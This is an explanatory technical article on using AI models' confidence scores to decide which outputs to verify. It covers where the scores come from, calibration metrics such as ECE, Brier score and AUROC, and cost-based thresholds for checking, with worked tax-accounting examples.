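# Using model confidence to decide which outputs to verify, and whether its calibration carries over to new inputs and new models

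## Confidence, calibration and the decision to check

Selective verification means checking only some of an AI model's outputs and using a confidence score to choose which. Suppose a language model has answered 10,000 tax questions, 2,000 of them wrongly, and there is money for an accountant to check 1,000 answers. If the accountant picks 1,000 at random, about 200 will be wrong. Now suppose a second program gives every answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the accountant checks the 1,000 answers with the lowest scores. If 600 of those are wrong, the accountant corrects three times as many errors for the same money, leaving 1,400 instead of about 1,800. With any score, the accountant could find at most 1,000 errors, because finding each one takes a check.

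Using model confidence to decide which outputs to check predates chatbots. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) turns employers' written accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes. People did all of this work until 2014. Since then a machine-learning model has proposed codes, and the agency accepts a proposal only if the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. By 2019 the model was assigning about 85% of all codes. In the sciences, the shortage of capacity to check outputs is more recent. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents that produce hypotheses far faster than laboratories can test them. It also cites AlphaFold, the company's protein-structure predictor, which reports a confidence for each part of a prediction so that researchers can tell when to use another method. But it calls trustworthy confidence for open-ended scientific reasoning an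 unsolved problem.

The *generator* is the model that writes the answers. The *checker* is whatever assigns the confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. *Verification* is the costly step that determines whether the answer is correct, such as an accountant's review, a laboratory assay or a run of software tests. Its result is the *correctness label*, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the literature, "verifier" can mean either the checker or whatever performs verification. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, call the checker's scoring weak verification and the costly step strong verification. Their system uses the weak score to decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or run the strong check.

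A checker can be the generator grading its own answer, a different language model, or a predictor trained for the purpose. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "correctness model" for any system that estimates the probability that a given response to a given query is right. A setup can also include several checkers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies a pool of cheap checkers that differ in price and accuracy, backed by a costly oracle.

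### Where the scores come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The simplest confidence score combines these probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this always makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers usually average them instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.41, a geometric mean of 0.74 and an arithmetic mean of 0.77. The score requires no further model runs, because the model already computed the probabilities when it generated the answer.

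Token probabilities measure how likely the wording was. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, note that a true claim with many possible paraphrases may have a low probability in each of them. Conversely, a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong number may write that number with near certainty, because the number follows from the faulty steps before it. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on three sets of mathematical word problems. In all fifteen pairings of model and problem set, averaging over the whole response gave scores closer to the true accuracy than averaging over the final answer alone.

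Another approach is to ask a model directly whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and used the probability of the first option as a score, which they called P(True). A common version divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" to exclude probability assigned to other tokens. When the prompt contained no worked examples, typical scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated, and adding a handful of examples improved them. P(True) requires a further pass over the question and answer, although Ma and colleagues cut the extra token processing by 88% by appending the True/False question to the original response while the model still held it in memory.

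Both of these methods need token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage avoids this problem because it needs only text. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researchers show the model its own full response and ask for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Training can help. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, using its measured accuracy on each type of question as the percentage it should learn to give.

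Agreement among repeated samples is a fourth source of confidence scores. The generator answers the same question many times, and the score is the share of samples that match the most common answer, so 40 out of 50 gives 0.8. Free-text answers need a rule for what counts as a match. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then measure how widely the samples are spread across the groups. They note that the method finds errors that change from sample to sample, but does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

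Such repeated mistakes can be common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, the largest model reached agreement of 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Even random guesses among four options agree about a quarter of the time, so although agreement lies between 0 and 1, nothing in how it is calculated makes it a probability that the answer is correct. Measuring agreement across fifty samples also takes about fifty times as much computation as generating one answer.

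The last source of confidence scores is a predictor trained on past correctness. Xiao and colleagues collected records consisting of a prompt, a model's response and a correctness label, and fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 of them at a time to say "yes" or "no" to whether the response was correct. The probability of "yes" is the score. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor that takes only the question as input. They sampled 30 answers to each question and taught the model to predict the share that would be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its comparison a design that needs less compute, a linear function fitted to the model's internal activations. All of these predictors need labels, so someone must already have verified answers to particular questions from particular generators.

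### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A checker is *calibrated* if, among the outputs with score p, a fraction p is correct:

Pr(correct | score = p) = p, for every p that the checker uses.

If confidence scores have good *calibration*, seven in ten of the answers scored 0.7 should be right. *Accuracy* is the share of the generator's answers that are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A system can do well on any one of the three and poorly on the other two.

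- Nine of the ten are correct and every one has a score of 0.5. Accuracy is high, but the scores are far too low and cannot tell the one bad answer from the rest.
- Five are correct and every one has a score of 0.5. The checker is perfectly calibrated and of no use for choosing what to check.
- Five are correct, with scores of 0.99, and five are wrong, with scores of 0.98. The ranking is flawless. The numbers are badly wrong, since none of the answers at 0.98 is correct.

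Kiyani and colleagues point out that a checker that always outputs the average accuracy is calibrated but gives no information about any particular answer. They also want *sharpness*, meaning scores that are often near 0 or 1.

Which property matters depends on the decision. The accountant with 1,000 checks and one batch of answers needs only discrimination, because the checks go to the lowest-scoring answers, and halving every score does not change which ones those are. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) notes that methods for a limited checking budget typically use uncertainty either to rank all the outputs, as here, or to set an adaptive threshold.

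Calibration comes in as soon as someone asks how many errors are left. If the 9,000 unchecked answers have an average score of 0.95, calibrated scores would imply about 450 remaining errors. In the example there are 1,400. The checker has picked a good set of answers to verify and has understated what remains by a factor of three, and a manager who relied on the lower figure might well decide not to pay for more checks. A fixed threshold such as the one at BLS is exposed to the same problem, because whether 0.9 is a safe place to stop checking depends on how often answers at 0.9 are right. (How to set such a threshold from the costs of errors and checks is a separate calculation.)

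The definition also doesn't specify which outputs the fraction p is measured over. Kiyani and colleagues specify this by drawing prompts from some distribution, answering them with a fixed generator, and judging the answers with a fixed strong verifier. Calibration is a relation between the score and all three, so a change in the questions, the generator or the standard of correctness can undo it even if the checker's own code stays the same.

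### The argument for selective verification

*BudgetVerify* (2026) describes a system for financial questions that decides whether to leave each answer alone, check it lightly or solve the problem again. For all six generators tested, the first spending on verification improved accuracy a lot, and further spending improved it less. Leaving easy answers alone saved money with little loss of accuracy.

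A general policy of verifying only the low-scoring outputs and trusting the rest needs more support than results like that provide. It relies on five premises.

1. **Scores separate right from wrong outputs.** Otherwise the accountant might as well draw lots. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, give the optimistic case. For an image classifier and a language model alike, they found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy even before any correction of the scores.

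2. **The numbers mean the same on future inputs as where they were measured.** Hao and colleagues fitted a correction on one half of a dataset and tried it on the other. On images the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.03, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.18 to 0.09. Both halves came from the same source, however, and next year's inputs may not. In 2020 BLS did not leave the matter to its threshold: staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, because such cases were new and numerous.

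3. **They mean the same whichever model wrote the answer.** Companies replace their generators often, and many run several side by side. If a checker scores one model's answers 0.1 higher than equally reliable answers from another, then even a simple ranking of the pooled answers goes wrong, and the accountant spends too much time on the second model's work. Hao and colleagues depend on comparable scores when they use calibrated confidence to decide whether a small model's answer will do or a large model should take over, though they calibrate each model separately beforehand.

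4. **Verification catches the errors sent to it.** The opening example assumed an accountant who recognises all 600 errors in the pile. One who misses a quarter of them corrects 450. Where the costly check is itself a language model, as in *BudgetVerify*, it may share blind spots with the generator. Even the labels behind a calibration measurement can come from a model: Xiao and colleagues used one, with access to the reference answers, to grade free-form responses.

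5. **Errors left unchecked are few and would be noticed.** This is the premise people are least likely to state. A correct verdict exists in principle for every answer, but, as Kiyani and colleagues stress, the system observes it only when it buys the strong check. An answer that passes on a high score yields no label. If high scores gradually became less reliable, the extra errors would collect among the answers that nobody examines, and the records of completed checks could look much as they did before.

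The five premises can fail separately. A checker may rank answers well on every new dataset even as its confidence scores stop matching how often the answers are correct. Or it may stay calibrated on new questions but not when a different model generates the answers. The sections below examine each premise.

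## How calibration is measured

Measuring calibration takes a sample of outputs that have both a confidence score and a correctness label. Suppose an accountant has verified 1,000 answers picked at random. The checker gave 500 of them a score of 0.9, and 400 of those are correct. It gave the other 500 a score of 0.6, and 300 of those are correct, so the generator's accuracy is 0.7. The score of 0.6 matches the 60% of those answers that are correct, but only 80% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. This sample is enough to compute all the common measures.

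### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) describe the usual method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into equal intervals, or bins, and each output goes in the bin that contains its score. The next step is to calculate each bin's average score and the share of its outputs that are correct, and to draw a bar as high as that share. If the checker is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. A bar below the diagonal shows overconfidence, because those outputs were right less often than their scores implied, and a bar above it shows underconfidence.

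With ten bins, the accountant's sample produces two bars. The bar for scores between 0.5 and 0.6 has the correct height, 0.6. The bar for scores between 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.8 high, which is 0.1 too low.

Meteorologists were compiling such tables by 1920, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). Guo and colleagues used the diagrams to compare two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 5-layer network of a 1990s design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

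The bars do not show how many outputs each bin holds, so a gap based on five outputs looks as serious as one based on 500. A report can address this by printing a histogram of the scores alongside, or by choosing the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of outputs. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes both equal-count and equal-width bins.

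### Expected and maximum calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Maximum calibration error is the largest single gap:

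MCE = max over b of |accuracy_b − average score_b|

In the accountant's sample the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half the outputs, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05 and MCE is 0.1.

If a different checker gave all 1,000 answers a score of 0.7, they would all land in one bin. Because 70% of them are correct, ECE and MCE would both be 0, but the scores would be useless for choosing which answers to verify. For this reason, *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models to state their confidence, reports two other measures alongside ECE.

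### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss assign a penalty to each output and average the penalties, without any bins. Write p for the score and y for the correctness label, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In the Brier score, the penalty for an answer scored 0.9 is 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average penalty is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17 over the 500 answers scored 0.9, and 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 over the 500 scored 0.6. The Brier score for the whole sample is the average of the two, 0.205. The checker that always gives 0.7 gets a slightly worse score, 0.21. Log loss ranks the two in the same order, at 0.609 and 0.611.

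Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a checker gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra proves it. If an answer is correct with probability q and the checker reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. For log loss, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at p = q. Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. With the plain distance |p − y|, for example, an answer with a true probability of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 − 0.6p, so the checker does best by reporting 1.

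The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme scores. The Brier penalty for one output never exceeds 1, but a wrong answer scored exactly 1 has an infinite log loss. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore clip scores to stay at least one millionth away from 0 and 1. Even with clipping, a wrong answer at "100%" has a log loss of 13.8, which adds about 0.014 to the average over 1,000 outputs. That is seven times the difference in log loss between the two checkers above. When a language model often states near-maximum confidence, its log loss can depend mainly on a few wrong answers like this.

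Log loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues saw test error fall from 29% to 27% during part of their 110-layer network's training, while log loss on the test images rose. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with other things, but it can be taken apart. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, cite the meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 paper for the decomposition. Group the outputs by score, and let group k have score s_k, accuracy a_k and a share w_k of the outputs. Let a be the overall accuracy. Then

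Brier score = a(1 − a) − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + Σ w_k (s_k − a_k)².

The formula follows from the algebra above because the average penalty within one group is (s_k − a_k)² + a_k(1 − a_k), and averaging a_k(1 − a_k) over the groups gives the first two terms.

- **Uncertainty**, a(1 − a), depends only on the generator's accuracy. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- **Resolution**, the term with the minus sign, measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy. Here the groups are at 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.1 away from 0.7, so resolution is 0.01.
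- **Miscalibration**, the last term, is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Here it is half of 0.1², or 0.005.

The total is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.205. The checker that always outputs 0.7 has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its total is 0.21.

Correcting 0.9 to 0.8 would remove the 0.005 and bring the score down to 0.20. Any further improvement has to come from resolution, which means separating correct answers from incorrect ones more finely. Suppose the 500 answers in the upper group include 250 on payroll tax, 95% of them correct, and 250 on inheritance tax, 65% correct. A score of 0.8 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but scoring each topic at its own accuracy would raise resolution from 0.010 to about 0.021. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts from the problem that predictions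 with the same confidence can still carry different risks of error after calibration.

The uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading when comparing checkers across generators. If a new generator is 95% accurate, a checker that assigns 0.95 to every answer gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far below 0.205, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A fair comparison uses the same outputs for every checker, or compares each score with what a constant checker would get.

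### AUROC and rank invariance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one, and random scores give 0.5.

The accountant's sample has 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones, which makes 210,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 400 × 200 = 80,000 of these pairs, the correct answer has a score of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 100,000, the scores are equal, and each tie counts as half. AUROC is therefore (80,000 + 50,000) / 210,000, or about 0.62. With the constant checker, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

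Applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, because the function preserves order and ties, so each pair of outputs still counts as the same win, tie or loss. For example, replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 0.6 with 0.98 leaves AUROC at 0.62 but raises ECE from 0.05 to 0.285. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability. Afrin and Shihab state this invariance as a proposition and note that it holds in every domain, so a checker's ranking may carry over to a new task even if its calibration does not.

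A correction preserves the ranking of outputs only if it is strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, a common correction method, fits a step function that never decreases but has flat steps, so outputs on the same step get equal scores and lose their original order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, list isotonic regression among the methods that leave the ranking unchanged, which is true except for these ties. They do warn that histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, makes the choice among outputs in the same bin effectively random.

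### Risk-coverage curves

AUROC averages over every threshold a system might use to decide which outputs to accept and which to verify. The risk-coverage curve shows each threshold separately. The system accepts outputs in order of score, starting with the highest. *Coverage* is the share accepted without verification, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. If the accountant has time to check half of the 1,000 answers, coverage is 0.5. The accepted answers are the 500 scored 0.9, of which 100 are wrong, so selective risk is 0.2. At full coverage it is 0.3. The constant checker has a selective risk of about 0.3 at every coverage, because it accepts at random.

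Rabanser and Papernot bound how low the curve can go using a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct output before any incorrect one. For a generator with accuracy a, the error rate among accepted outputs is then 0 up to coverage a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. With accuracy 0.7, the error rate would be 0 at coverage 0.5 and 0.125 at coverage 0.8. At coverage 0.5, the accountant's checker has an error rate 0.2 above the bound.

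Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this measure favours generators that were already accurate. AUROC avoids that bias, but a checker with a higher AUROC does not always have a better area under the curve. When the checking budget is known, reading the curve at the coverage the budget allows is simpler.

### Where ECE misleads

The choice of bins affects ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the answers are scored 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half are scored 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. With ten bins, ECE is 0.1. With two bins, all the answers fall in the upper one, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough data to ignore sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They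 also tested a classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after standard recalibration. With fifteen bins, a common choice, the estimated calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

Using more bins causes the opposite problem. Each bin holds fewer outputs, so its gap is noisier, and because ECE takes absolute values, noise in either direction counts as error. If a perfectly calibrated checker scores 20 outputs at 0.8, 16 will be correct on average, but the number varies, and the expected gap between accuracy and score is about 0.07. With 2,000 outputs, it is about 0.007. A small test set can therefore make a well-calibrated checker look poorly calibrated. Afrin and Shihab had only 24 test items for each transfer between tasks. They used Brier score and log loss as their main measures and treated ECE as secondary,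 citing a 2022 analysis by Roelofs and colleagues of the bias in ECE with fixed bins.

Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected noise. For the squared calibration error, which is the miscalibration term of the Brier score, it is

Σ w_k [(s_k − a_k)² − a_k(1 − a_k) / (n_k − 1)],

where n_k is the number of outputs in group k. For the accountant's 1,000 answers the correction is small, from 0.0050 to 0.0046. If the same proportions had come from only 100 answers, the estimate would fall to about 0.0009, so most of the apparent miscalibration could be chance. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, and with the number of bins itself if nothing is subtracted. They also give a correction for ECE.

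Błasiok and Nakkiran remove the bins altogether. Their SmoothECE averages the residuals, y − p, over neighbouring scores, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and then adds up the absolute values of these local averages across the range:

smECE = ∫ |average of K(t, p) × (y − p)| dt

The kernel K is a bell curve around t, reflected at 0 and 1 so that scores near the ends do not have too few neighbours. A wider curve gives a lower calibration error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method uses binary search to find the width that equals the resulting error, so the user has nothing to tune.

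Smoothing also prevents tiny changes in scores from causing large jumps in ECE. If half of all answers are correct and every score is 0.5, ECE is 0. If the correct answers' scores then rise to 0.501 and the wrong ones' fall to 0.499, ECE without bins jumps to 0.499, because each score now perfectly predicts correctness but is still close to 0.5. SmoothECE barely changes, since the two groups are close enough for their residuals to cancel. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies such jumps in ECE in general. SmoothECE doesn't measure how useful the scores are, however, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that SmoothECE plots leave out sharpness, which makes it hard to see what one correction method gives up compared with another.

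The most serious weakness of ECE for selective verification is that it averages over all outputs, while the errors that go unchecked are all among the accepted ones. Consider 950 answers scored 0.6, of which 60% are correct, and 50 answers scored 0.99, of which 40 are correct. ECE is 0.05 × 0.19, or just under 0.01, which most papers would report as excellent. But a firm that accepts only answers scored above 0.95 expects an error rate of 1% and gets 20%. MCE would be 0.19 here, but it can also be high because a single bin is badly off by chance. Comparing the average score with the accuracy among accepted outputs is a better test, provided there are enough labels. If the scores are calibrated, 200 answers scored 0.99 should contain two errors on average, so finding four would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

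Some researchers instead measure confidence separately on right and wrong answers. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) had language models compete against human quiz teams on questions whose clues get gradually easier, and scored confidence on each question. The models were more overconfident than people on wrong answers and relatively underconfident on correct ones. Figures like these reflect discrimination as much as calibration. Even after the accountant's checker is perfectly recalibrated, its average score on correct answers is only 0.71, because its scores don't fully separate correct answers from wrong ones.

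### Does better calibration help to find errors?

A strictly increasing correction to the confidence scores cannot change which outputs get checked under a fixed budget. But many methods for improving calibration change how the model is trained, which can affect which outputs get checked. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several of these methods on image classifiers in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, using the probability of the predicted class as the confidence score. The methods included *mixup*, which trains a network on blends of two images, and *label smoothing*, which trains it towards slightly less than full certainty in the right class.

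On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.14% to 2.97%, but it also reduced AUROC from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by about nine points. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, cut ECE to 1.60% and left AUROC almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these methods reduce overconfidence partly by lowering confidence in correct predictions, so the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports the same pattern for many methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

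The harm from mixup depends on the confidence threshold. Zhu and colleagues also report the share of errors accepted when the threshold is loose enough to accept 95% of correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, mixup slightly reduced that share for all four network designs, from 45% to 41% for the 110-layer network, even though AUROC fell for all four. The damage was therefore at stricter thresholds, where a system accepts only its most confident outputs. These are the thresholds that matter to a firm that verifies most of its outputs.

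Temperature scaling is more contested. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, without changing the predicted classes. Zhu and colleagues found that it made error detection slightly worse or hardly changed it. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC as well as ECE. Rabanser and Papernot explain that it can affect ranking when there are more than two classes, because the change in the top probability depends on how the rest is spread. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 turns the top values into 0.49 and 0.52, so the second image now ranks first. Rabanser and Papernot regard such gains as real but limited. In their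 tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the distance from perfect ranking largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most. If a checker gives a single score for "correct", there are only two classes, so temperature scaling cannot change the ranking.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of a model that predicts 25 medical conditions, seems to suggest the opposite. Setting aside uncertain cases helped less, or even hurt, for conditions where calibration was worse among patients who had the condition. This is a correlation across conditions, so it doesn't establish that recalibration would fix the problem. But recalibration could fix it if the system measures certainty as distance from 0.5. For example, if a model gives one patient a 10% chance of disease and another an 80% chance,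 certainty is higher for the first. If recalibration changes those figures to 30% and 90%, certainty becomes higher for the second, even though the order of the disease probabilities hasn't changed.

Even without any correction, better calibration doesn't always come with better ranking. Among the 523 classifiers, one family had worse ECE and better AUROC as its models grew, and another showed the reverse. For language models, Finlay and colleagues report that their training method gave a 30-billion-parameter model the best ECE of the methods compared on a set of math problems, but only competitive Brier scores and AUROC. Calibration error alone is therefore a poor way to predict which checker will find the most errors.

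### Choosing a measure

Selective risk at the coverage the checks allow is the figure to compare when the number of checks is fixed, or AUROC if that number is still unknown. When the threshold is fixed, or the goal is to estimate the remaining errors, the figure to compare is the gap between the average score and the accuracy of the accepted outputs. The Brier score and log loss are suited to comparing two checkers overall on the same outputs. The table applies these measures to the accountant's 1,000 answers, assuming half are checked.

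| Question | Measure | Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 | Always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many errors are left among the 500 accepted answers? | Selective risk at coverage 0.5 | 100 (risk 0.20) | about 150 (risk 0.30) |
| How many errors do the scores predict there? | 500 × (1 − average accepted score) | 50 | 150 |
| How well do the scores rank answers when the budget is unknown? | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |
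| How far are scores from accuracy on average? | ECE | 0.05 | 0 |
| How far are they in the worst bin? | MCE | 0.10 | 0 |
| How good are the scores overall as probabilities? | Brier score; log loss | 0.205; 0.609 | 0.210; 0.611 |

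## From a confidence score to a decision to verify

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong, what an undetected error would cost and what the check costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, L the loss from an undetected error and c the price of a check. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. A perfect check replaces that with a certain cost of c, so verification pays when

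(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

If a wrong tax answer costs a firm L = 20 and an accountant's review costs c = 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected loss of 2 and is worth checking, while one with p = 0.98 has an expected loss of 0.4 and is not. The threshold depends only on the ratio c/L, so the firm can measure both in dollars or both in hours.

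C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that Chow's solution assumes the true probabilities are known. In practice, developers estimate them and put the estimates into the formula, which is called the plug-in rule. Selective verification uses the confidence score in place of p.

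The rule doesn't require every probability to be accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, for example, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule does require estimates of the costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculates the cost of a human check as review time multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. The loss from an error is usually harder to estimate.

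The same reasoning works when the alternative to accepting an output is to do nothing. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete a user's files. Suppose running a correct call is better than doing nothing by a, and running a wrong one is worse by b. The system should run the call when p, the probability that it is correct, is greater than b/(a + b). If a is 1, the threshold is 0.9 for b = 9, 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.1 for b = 1/9.

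### Checks that make mistakes

Accountants miss errors and sometimes "correct" answers that were right. Let d be the share of wrong answers that the check catches, f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, and k the cost of each false alarm. A check now has an expected cost of c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L + pfk, where the middle term is for errors that slip through. Comparing this with (1 − p)L, verification pays when

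(1 − p)dL > c + pfk, which is the same as p < (dL − c) / (dL + fk).

If the accountant catches three quarters of the errors and raises no false alarms, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 14/15, or about 0.93. If the accountant also wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers, at a cost of 10 each, the threshold falls to about 0.90, and answers with scores between 0.90 and 0.95 are no longer worth checking. If the check catches only 5% of errors, dL is 1, which is no more than the price of the check, so no answer is worth checking, however low its score.

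*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a simpler version for fields that software reads from invoices and bank statements. If a reviewed field still has a probability r of being wrong, review is worthwhile when p < 1 − r − c/L. This treats r as the same for every field. But a reviewer who misses a quarter of all errors leaves 10% of fields wrong if 60% were right before review, and only 1.25% if 95% were. Using d and f avoids this problem, and a firm can measure both by giving reviewers some outputs known to be wrong and some known to be correct. The paper concludes that no single threshold suits all fields, because a misread account number can cost far more than a misread description.

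### What miscalibration costs

Suppose the checker gives each answer in a group a score of 0.97, but only 85% of them are right. With a threshold of 0.95, the firm accepts them all. The expected loss from accepting each answer is 0.15 × 20 = 3, while checking it would cost 1. Over 1,000 such answers, the firm saves 1,000 in checking costs but has an expected loss of 3,000 from errors.

Scores that are too low also cost money, but less. If answers scored 0.90 are really right 99% of the time, the firm pays 1 to check each answer and avoids an expected loss of only 0.2. With perfect checks, underconfidence wastes at most the price of the check, here 1, while overconfidence can cost up to L − c, or 19. Miscalibration costs nothing if the score and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold.

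Subramani and colleagues measured such losses for tool calls. They used the probability that Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, assigned to its own call as the confidence score. In the setting where a wrong call loses 9 points and a correct one gains 1, acting on this confidence score averaged about −1.5 points per request, compared with 0 for never calling a tool. A standard recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.31 to 0.04 and raised the average to 0.000, which eliminated the loss but was no better than never calling a tool.

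Small changes in scores can also greatly change reviewers' workload. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied a threshold of 0.90 to math answers from a Qwen model. Recalibration lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero, and reviewers would have to check all of the answers instead of 27%. The total expected loss barely changes, because checking and accepting an answer have almost the same expected loss at those scores.

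A developer who chooses the threshold from data doesn't need to treat confidence scores as probabilities. If answers scored 0.97 are right 85% of the time, a threshold fitted to data will be higher to compensate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses this approach for a system that passes difficult questions to a second model. It tries a grid of thresholds on training questions, keeps the one with the highest average reward and evaluates it on test questions. Dey and colleagues found that, in 23 of 24 settings, choosing a threshold for the original scores gave a lower average loss than choosing one for scores corrected by their own method. The approach still depends on the second premise of selective verification, that the scores keep the same relation to accuracy on future inputs.

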